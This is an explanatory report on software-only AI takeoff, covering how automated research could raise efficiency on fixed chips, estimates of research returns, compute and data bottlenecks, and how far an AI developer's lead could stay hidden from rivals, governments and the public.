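# Software-Only Takeoff and Whether an AI Lead Could Stay Invisible

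## What a software-only takeoff is, and what could be invisible about a lead

A software-only takeoff is a period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve the algorithms and data behind AI while the stock of chips stays the same. The improved systems then do the next round of research and produce still better systems. Many writers call this a software intelligence explosion. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design a still better machine. Good's argument covered machines in general, but later writers separated software from hardware. This distinction matters for secrecy because outsiders can count chips and the buildings that hold them, while a better training method may be a few files on a computer the developer already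 owns.

### Chips, training and experiments

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use some of it to train models, which means processing an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to improve its predictions. They use some to run finished models for users. Much of the rest goes to experiments, often small training runs that test whether an idea works before they try it in a full-sized run.

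Experiments and other preparatory work take a larger share of AI companies' spending on computing than is commonly assumed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for work such as experiments, basic research and synthetic data (training material that models themselves generate). At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings were unusually detailed, final runs took about 23% and 12% of the spending. Chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a big run, so experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending. Even so, a company that wants to use AI for AI research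 already has many chips doing research.

Better software gets more out of those chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and needs all of them for 90 days to train a model of a certain ability. Its researchers then find a method that reaches the same ability with half the computation. The company can now train the model in 45 days, or train it on 50,000 chips and use the rest for experiments. It can also use all 100,000 chips for the full 90 days to train a model that would have taken 200,000 under the old method. To match that model, a rival with 100,000 chips but without the method would have to buy another 100,000 and find a building and electricity for them. Two more discoveries of the same size would let the company's original 100,000 chips do the training work of 800,000.

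Researchers express this as effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

In the example, the efficiency gain is first 2 and later 8, while the training compute stays the same. Anson Ho gives the definition and a real case in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better than its 2020 model GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, although the two took about the same compute to train. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses the convention that effective compute doubles every 12 months if the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the doubling time for language models at roughly eight months.

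The formula simplifies how efficiency improves. People usually call the efficiency gain "algorithmic progress", but Ho thinks that most of it may come from better data. The formula also assumes that a new method multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale, while some methods help more in bigger runs. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern is general, some of the progress credited to new ideas came from a few old ideas becoming more useful as companies added chips, and a developer that stopped adding chips would gain less from its research than the historical trend suggests. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards,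 and applying their results to large models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper for the research organization Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement.

- In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, training data and the techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training. The central case is a leading AI company that automates all of its own research and engineering.
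- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of semiconductor firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines for making them. Better chips then train and run better AI.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips. Taken all the way, this includes mining the raw materials and putting up the factories.

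The software loop begins when AI systems think of a change to the training method, write the code and test it on some of the company's existing chips. The company puts whatever works into its next model. Training that model takes about three months, which is the main delay in the loop, though improvements made after the main training take much less time. The new model then joins the research. It either has better ideas or needs less computing power to run, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Each round can happen without construction or new hardware. Davidson and colleagues describe software as "entirely virtual" and expect AI to automate it first, partly for that reason and partly because AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them.

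The chip technology loop comes closer to this than one might expect. Davidson and colleagues define it as getting better chips out of the same number of factories, which is also mostly a matter of thinking, and a factory can begin printing a new design within weeks. But a new design doesn't help AI until there are many of the new chips, and printing enough to match the existing stock would take about a year, if Nvidia's sales are a fair guide to how fast the stock grows. Someone also has to introduce the new techniques in the factories, and ship, install and power the chips. The chip production loop is delayed by years, because chip factories take that long to build.

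Each loop also needs different people. The owners of existing chips and algorithms could run the software loop alone, and Davidson and colleagues think this would most likely happen in the United States, possibly inside one company. Better chips would bring in firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Mass production would involve mining, construction and energy companies, perhaps including some in China and the Gulf states. Davidson and colleagues use these differences to work out who would hold power. The differences matter just as much for who would find out, since a supplier would know about any unusual order it had to fill.

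A pure software takeoff is an idealization. AI companies keep buying chips whatever their researchers discover, so a real lead would come partly from hardware and partly from software, which requires no new buildings that outsiders could see. The loops can also follow one another. A developer in a hurry would first pursue the improvements with the shortest delays, and as those ran out it would turn to chip design and then to factories. At that point it would need outsiders again, so a lead might grow out of sight only at first. How much could happen in that period depends on the strength of the software loop, which Davidson and colleagues give about even odds of accelerating on its own.

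### What can be hidden, and from whom

In this report, an invisible lead is an advantage in AI capability whose size or growth a given outsider does not know. The outsider may still know the company, its founders and the address of its data centers. During the Second World War, someone living near Bletchley Park, an English country house, could know that the government guarded the gate and that many people worked inside, but have no idea that those workers were reading messages Germany had enciphered on its Enigma machines.

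The fact least likely to stay hidden about a leading AI company is that its project exists. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate the power, computing capacity and cost of the 96 large AI sites in its data center directory. The largest by power is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns it, and Epoch AI lists it as "Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle". Its 1,037 megawatts would be enough to power a city the size of San Diego. A state or company could still try to keep a whole project secret, but it would have to hide its computing hardware as well as its research.

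How a developer uses its chips is much harder to know. Epoch AI says the sites in its directory may be used to experiment on, train or deploy models, and these uses have very different implications for a lead. A company that moved a third of its chips from answering customers' questions to running automated researchers would greatly change its prospects without changing its buildings. Sometimes even the user is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts a site in Nebraska at 237 megawatts, with computing power equal to 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". The site's capital cost was about $9 billion. A training method that needed half the compute would be worth as much as a second such site to whoever trains models there, but it would not show up in satellite images.

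Current capability is what the developer's best model can do today. Outsiders can test a model once the company releases it, but not while the company uses it only internally. A software takeoff would show first in these internal models, because the developer would want to use its best model for research before it had any reason to sell it.

An outsider can know a company's level of capability fairly well and still be wrong about its rate of progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from that record that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI had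 been releasing products all that time, but the test text came from its own codebase, so outsiders could not have measured the loss themselves, and they learned of the acceleration some nine months after it began. This shows that a leading company's pace can change a good deal on an important internal measure without the public having the figures. It does not prove a lead, because pretraining loss is only one of the things that determine what a finished model can do.

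All four of these facts can be hidden from some people and plain to others. Rival companies can study a developer's products and hire its staff. A rival state can do the same and also use spies. The developer's own government can ask questions and may have the legal power to require answers, while the public mostly learns what someone chooses to publish. Officials can still act if only the public is unaware of a lead, but if the home government is unaware too, only the company can decide what to do about it.

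In 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and their risks, a private version of a report on the risks of automated research, along with a lot of other unpublished data. The public got a redacted version, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR then assessed how far AI was speeding up research at the company. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other AI developers. So much of the best evidence on how fast Anthropic's research was moving stayed with the company and one group of outside evaluators, while anyone could look up Epoch AI's estimate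 of the power capacity at New Carlisle. OpenAI faced the same trade-off and chose to publish, at least on pretraining loss. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged shared safety measures to be more urgent.

Even to those with access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and METR reported significant uncertainty among its own researchers and Anthropic's. A company may not know exactly how fast it is progressing, and it knows less about its rivals, which have internal models of their own. Because a lead depends on both, a developer could be well ahead without being sure of it.

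The natural comparison for a software lead is one gained the ordinary way, by building data centers and filling them with chips. We can ask whether a software lead is harder to detect, and whether it could grow large before rivals or governments noticed. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, because a software lead might be very hard to see but stay small, or it might leave plenty of clues but grow faster than anyone could put them together.

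## How automated research could widen a lead on the same chips

The possible size of a software lead depends on how much each round of the software loop adds to the next. After each successful round, the company gets more AI research labor from the same chips.

Automated research could start with a large workforce, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that a company with enough chips to train a leading model of the time could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to rise to many millions within a few years. Each copy may do much less work than a human researcher, though. If the first models that can do the whole job have to think for thousands of seconds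 to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

Halving the computation that each copy needs would double this workforce. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further doubling of efficiency tends to take more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the work each doubling takes.

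### When each round is shorter than the last

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary company whose one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers will need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers will need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

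If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, and the third takes four and a half, ideas are still getting harder to find, but two AI researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and four finish the third in a little over a month. Because the workforce doubles every time, progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

The returns parameter, r, measures this for real research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and cumulative effort means all the work anyone has done on the problem so far. If S is the level of software and E is cumulative effort, then in suitable units

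S = E^r

With r = 2, for example, doubling the effort doubles the software twice, so S rises fourfold. Once AI does all the research, new effort arrives in proportion to S, since software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labor. So, again in suitable units,

dE/dt = S = E^r

Dividing by E gives the growth rate of effort, E^(r − 1). Software grows at r times that rate. If r is 1, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. As effort accumulates, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

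The same equation gives the length of each doubling. To double S, the company has to multiply E by 2^(1/r), which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 0.7 that factor is 1.35, so every doubling takes 35% longer than the last. At r = 3 it is 0.63. Eth and Davidson work through both values on the assumption that the first doubling after full automation takes a month:

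| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Days until software is 32 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 |

In the slowest case, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle, AI systems would still improve 30-fold in under a year. That is roughly the pace they think leading systems have been getting from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. So even if r is well below 1, a developer that automated its research might keep up something like the present pace for about a year afterwards without buying more chips, which would be enough to pull ahead of a rival that had not automated.

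At r = 3 the doublings get shorter so quickly that, under the equation, infinitely many fit into about 80 days. Nobody expects this to happen. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that each pass around the loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. However much better each generation is than the last, progress cannot become infinitely fast unless the generation time also shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord therefore thinks a period of faster-than-exponential progress would most likely end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

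Training runs could become shorter for a while. A company that makes training 30 times as efficient might use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a bigger model. By Eth and Davidson's arithmetic, if the first run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months, or 20 months if each takes nine-tenths as long. But every reduction in training time uses up efficiency that could have made the next model better.

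Another simplification is to treat software as one number. Eth and Davidson count an improvement in capability as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model of research behind this approach implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper separates efficiency, which adds AI workers, from capability, which expands the range of tasks those workers can do. Ord similarly argues that models that count only efficiency describe a "labour explosion" and probably understate what could happen, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. If that is right, a rival with plenty of chips might match the leader's number of AI researchers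 and still be unable to do some of the work.

### Estimates of r

The definition of r doesn't depend on who does the research, so Eth and Davidson could look for its value in past human research. The best data they found came from Epoch AI's study of image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

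Epoch AI's central estimates of r in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. Most of these fields have little to do with how companies build AI today, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs rather than how much computation. Eth and Davidson also made a cruder estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which would make r about 4.

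These figures leave out some kinds of progress. Companies also improve models after the main training, and better training methods can produce more capable models as well as cheaper ones. Eth and Davidson thought each of these might increase r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess for r was 1 to 4. But researchers made all the past gains while their supply of computation was growing, which let them run more and larger experiments every year. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply of chips. They put the chance of a software takeoff at 30% to 60%, assuming that the chips stay fixed and nobody deliberately slows progress.

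Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Companies improve models after the main training | 4 |
| The compute available for experiments stops growing | 3 |
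| There are no new scales of hardware with easy discoveries to make | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. The correction for more capable models matters most. Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 2, a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. Without that step, the estimate would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the beginning. Much of the case for acceleration therefore depends on how much more research a somewhat smarter model can do, which is hard to work out from data on image recognition. Davidson and Houlden allow for r being three times higher or lower than their estimate, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance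 that r starts above 1 at about 60%.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Eth and Davidson asked whether progress would accelerate, while Davidson and Houlden asked how much progress there would be before it ran out. The second question matters more for the size of a lead. Davidson and Houlden start from the moment a company fully automates its research, which they define as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much labor. They assume that the company's stock of chips stays the same and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

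Davidson and Houlden expect 900 times as much labor to speed up progress by much less than 900 times, because thirty researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work and all the AI systems have to share the same chips for their experiments. A simple economic formula gave a speed-up of about 15 times, and surveys of AI researchers implied 10 to 28 times, depending on the question. Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would probably have made some of the easy discoveries already. There is a separate dispute about how much a shortage of compute would slow the AI researchers down.

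After the initial speed-up, each doubling of software follows from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

With p = 1, this is the rule behind the table of doubling times above. The new parameter, p, is the number of times the pace of research doubles when parallel labor doubles. Davidson and Houlden's median for p is 0.3, meaning that twice as many AI researchers make progress only about 23% faster. Whether progress speeds up still depends on r, but a lower p makes any speedup or slowdown more gradual. With p = 0.3 instead of 1, each doubling at r = 3 takes 87% as long as the last instead of 63%, and each doubling at r = 0.7 takes 9% longer instead of 35%.

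Software also can't improve forever on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that after full automation it could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more efficient. A human brain may perform about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28, so matching human learning would gain roughly four orders of magnitude. They widen this to two to six to allow for uncertainty. They add four to ten for surpassing the brain through better training data, learning algorithms that biology could not produce, and AI systems that share knowledge directly instead of through language. In the model, r falls by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of those doublings, and progress slows from then on.

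Davidson and Houlden used the Monte Carlo method to turn these ranges into a forecast. A computer picks a random value for each parameter from its range, calculates how software would develop with those values, and repeats this many times. The share of runs with a given outcome is its estimated probability.

| Progress at the recent pace | In a year or less | In four months or less |
|---|---|---|
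| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of overall progress here includes gains from both chips and software. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of it, so the takeoff has to produce six years of software progress to count as three years overall. A company whose software improved eight times as fast as before, their median, would make four years of overall progress in one year even if r were exactly 1 and there were no further acceleration. Making ten years of progress in one year is much harder, because it would take a very large initial speed-up or a long period of acceleration. Acceleration would last that long only if the limits were far away and r stayed high until software got close to them.

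Davidson and Houlden also ran one version in which the company has to retrain its models from scratch and another in which automation arrives gradually. The broad conclusion was the same in both. They write that "the exact numbers here are obviously not to be trusted", and the limit on software is their least certain input.

Some readers objected that the range for that limit was too narrow. For example, Davidson and Houlden had guessed that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning might be worth a factor of 3 to 30, but they did not explain why it could not be 300 or three million. Their individual guesses also added up to as many as 14 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, which they cut to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and they might have counted some gains twice. One reader pointed out that very large improvements had happened before, since the cost of transistors fell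 by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was wider and that the most dramatic outcomes deserved more weight. He still thought the estimate was useful, because a gain of ten orders of magnitude would be larger than any seen in machine learning, and r might well fall below 1 before software improved that much. He reran the model after raising the upper end from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond human learning. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one rose by roughly ten percentage points. The objection therefore matters much more for the most extreme leads than for a lead of a few years.

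### How a lead of months could become a lead of years

Suppose two companies have the same number of chips, and one automates its research six months before the other. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. With their median speed-up of eight, the leader's software would double about every 11 days, or 16 times before the rival automated its own research. At the old pace, 16 doublings would have taken four years. Davidson and Houlden estimate that they are equal to about two years of AI progress from all sources.

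The lead is still six months, because the rival could follow the same path and reach the leader's current level half a year later. But the leader has much better AI in the meantime. Ord makes the general point that self-improvement widens the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, and makes it more likely that the winner takes all.

The same head start can produce a temporary lead or a decisive one, depending on r. In the simpler case, the first doubling takes a month and there is no penalty for working in parallel. If r is 1, the leader is six doublings ahead when the rival starts and stays that far ahead for as long as both continue. If r is 0.7, the leader is nearly four doublings ahead when the rival starts, but it is slowing down while the rival makes quick early gains, so six months later the gap is less than two doublings. If r is 3 and stays there, the leader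 goes through all its doublings in under three months, so it would reach whatever limit exists before the rival starts.

The gap could stay small if rivals start soon after the leader. If the second company started one month after the leader instead of six, the leader would be fewer than three doublings ahead at that point, even at the median speed-up of eight. More chips would also help a rival by letting it run more AI researchers and experiments. Davidson and colleagues expect the company that starts with the most chips and the best algorithms to have the fastest software takeoff, but one company may not have both.

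Published or leaked methods would also help a rival, which would get the higher S without putting in the effort, E, that it took to find them. One leaked discovery would only move the rival forward once, but a steady supply would limit the lead permanently. If every important method reached the rival within a month, and the rival could use it, the leader would never be much more than a month ahead on the calendar, though in a fast takeoff even a month might include several doublings.

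Diminishing returns would also eventually close the gap. As the leader's software approaches its limits, the leader runs out of improvements to find while the rival still has plenty. This helps only if the limits are close enough, or r is low enough, that the leader slows down before it uses its advantage to do something irreversible.

A rival that feared being left behind would want to know whether the leader's automated research loop had started. Eth and Davidson argue that companies and governments could more easily agree on limits if each were sure that nobody else was developing superhuman AI too quickly, because anyone doing so might pull far ahead with little warning. They add that this assurance has to work even though the parties may not trust each other much and software progress is hard to observe from outside.

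### Who would gain power

Davidson and colleagues think a software takeoff could concentrate power more than a takeoff that also depends on new hardware. If it went far enough for the first developer to pull well ahead, power could end up in one country or even one company. They mention the risk of that developer's leaders using its AI to carry out a coup.

If faster progress also required better chips, the owners of AI chips and algorithms would still be in direct control, but semiconductor firms would have leverage over them, because developers could not keep up the pace without new equipment and chips. Power would be spread even more widely if progress depended on building many factories. Countries that can expand industry quickly and regulate it lightly would have an advantage, and Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian states might do better than democracies on both counts. Those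 states might also find it easier to keep savings high enough to pay for the expansion.

One scenario they consider fairly plausible combines the two. A rapid software takeoff makes the first developer's software about a thousand times as efficient and then slows down, and faster growth resumes only after advances in chips or chip production. The developer would then have to bargain with chipmakers and their governments for more hardware, and its rivals could use that time to make the same software discoveries.

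## Whether a shortage of compute, data or practice would stop it

The model so far assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much research done. That would be reasonable if research were all thinking, but researchers also have to test their ideas, and in a software takeoff more and more of them would share the same chips. They might also run short of training data, real tasks to practice on, or the skill to invent anything new. Any such shortage would slow a hidden leader's progress, and could expose its lead, because it would have to get what it lacked from someone else.

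### When experiments run short of chips

To allow for scarce chips, let research effort arrive in proportion to S^a instead of S, where a lies between 0 and 1:

dE/dt = S^a = E^(a × r)

The growth rate of effort is then E^(a × r − 1), which rises only if a × r is above 1. Suppose a is one-half. Software that is four times as good still supplies four times as much research labor, but the company gets only twice as much research out of it, so r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before:

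| r | a = 1 | a = 1/2 | a = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The correction for a fixed stock of chips is separate from p, the penalty for many researchers working at once. The human research used to estimate r was already subject to that penalty, so p leaves the threshold at r = 1. A fixed stock of chips would be a new constraint, because AI companies have been adding chips as they added researchers.

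The size of a depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If a researcher with more time can design one careful test that does the work of ten careless ones, economists would call labor and compute substitutes. Labor and compute are complements if every idea needs its own compute-heavy test, however clever the researcher is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is 2, a company uses 2% more compute per researcher when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

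When σ is above 1, plentiful AI labor can do most of the research by itself, and a rises towards 1. When σ is below 1, a falls towards zero as AI researchers multiply, because they spend more of their time waiting for chips. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if ideas became so much easier to find that a fixed human staff would have set off an intelligence explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible.

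Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how much compute and labor companies had bought. They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Compute per employee grew a great deal, and they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labor good substitutes.

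But the companies' biggest models also grew over those years, and researchers may need experiments close to the size of the biggest training run. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, yet labor's share of spending had fallen, as happens with complements. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

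So the same 27 observations support both answers, and neither is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate by You (2025) that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which would make research compute closer to nine times training compute. A wrong ratio doesn't affect the first estimate as long as the true ratio was constant. It is a bigger problem for the second, because assuming a constant ratio fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure the effect of that number. Even the first estimate fell to 0.89, just on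 the complements side of the line, when they calculated compute prices differently, although they describe all their checks as giving similar results.

Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and use a method that does not need σ. They multiply the strengths of the three steps in the loop: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI capabilities, and how much more capable AI adds to research effort. The first is r, and the product of the other two is a. They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. For the acceleration to sustain itself, one more ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers'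 reports of how much AI helps them that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, which makes a × r about 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising lately. It also describes a time when people still did much of the research, which is partly why a was low, regardless of the supply of chips.

A cruder approach to full automation assumes that σ is 1. In that case a stays constant, and it equals labor's share of research spending if companies spend efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models. That would put a at about one-third, so r would have to exceed 3. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r is 1.2, which already includes a cut of a quarter for a freeze in experiment compute. Undoing that cut, to avoid counting the shortage twice, gives 1.6, only about half of the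 3 required.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out experiment compute, and its central estimate of the return on efficiency research is still only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Even a small correction of this kind, with an a of 0.93, would bring the central estimate down to 1. Progress accelerates in 49% of the paper's simulated cases, but that share depends on the chosen ranges and is not a forecast.

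Evidence from inside a leading company is more favorable to a takeoff. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), written after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, argues that extra labor had already sped up research about twofold without a matching increase in compute. Davidson takes this to rule out a compute bottleneck from the start, but still finds a later one plausible. The speed-up doesn't settle the value of a, because even with a at one-third, progress would double if AI multiplied research labor by eight.

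A leader that needed more chips for experiments could first take them from its own customers, which requires no construction. Once those ran out, it would have a strong reason to buy more, because with a at one-third, doubling the number of AI researchers adds 26% to research effort, while doubling the experiment chips adds 59%. Tens of thousands of new chips need a building and a power supply, so this shortage would make a software lead easier for outsiders to detect from above.

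### Methods that pay off only in large training runs

A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of the largest training run, and some methods help much more in a large run than in a small one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A company that discovered it and then bought many more chips would record a large gain from the algorithm, but would have gained much less if it had kept only its original chips.

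*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the source of the earlier comparison between Transformers and LSTMs, suggests that most past progress was of this sort. Previous research had estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The team trained small models and removed well-known improvements, first one at a time and then all together. Combined, the improvements, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, raised efficiency by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so their effects partly overlap.

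When the team extends the measured trends to the training runs of 2023, the improvements account for a 3,360-fold gain, and two changes supply 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributes a factor of 3.7. At 10^16 operations, total progress over the same years may have been only 20-fold. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and the other techniques that companies now apply after the main training, so it covers only part of what automated researchers would work on.

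Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this to a fixed supply of compute, using an earlier version of the figures. With growing training runs, efficiency doubled about every seven months from 2017 to 2025. If every run had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of the gain would have come from the Transformer. Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs, so halving efficiency growth also halves r. But Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already allows for part of this slowdown, so it should not be halved.

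Davidson accepts that scale dependence makes a software takeoff less likely but thinks the effect is small, because the effect depends on how a company measures its progress. Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company reports that its algorithms became 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the larger run, it should test the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. The 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the resulting model, which would make the 2026 methods 2.5 times as efficient.

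The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. Comparing today's models with an LSTM from 2012 brings in a decade of growth in compute. The choice of reference model also matters in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where a series of ever larger modern models appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

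Davidson made up all the numbers in the example, but even with those numbers, "small" may understate the change. A fall from 3.3 to 2.5 cuts the yearly growth rate by about a quarter, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson asks companies to run their new methods at last year's scale and publish the result, which would provide real numbers to replace the invented ones.

Past rates may also underestimate future progress. Forethought points out that each new scale of compute might make a fresh set of methods worth finding, so a takeoff that began on very large clusters could have access to discoveries that were impossible on smaller ones. But finding them might take a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that this was true of developing and validating the largest past advances. A leader would have to run some experiments near full size to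 tell a great method from a mediocre one, and each would occupy chips that could have run thousands of small tests. Once it had found what its existing clusters could reveal, it would need a bigger cluster to find more.

### Running out of data

Better algorithms may have mattered less than better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and data and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data raised efficiency 12.0-fold over the period, and newer recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, so newer data helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

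The 2019 collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By 2025, researchers used scrapes of the whole internet and trained separate programs to pick out the text that would help a model most.

These models were tiny, trained with less than a millionth of the compute used for a leading model, and their benchmark scores were noisy. Patel and Han doubt that the ratio would hold at larger scales. A small model has so little capacity that every bad page hurts it, while a large one can take in a lot of poor text and still learn from the rest. Filtering too strictly can hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times. The experiment also understates the value of work on models, much of which made larger training runs possible. It did not test synthetic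 data, which companies now use widely.

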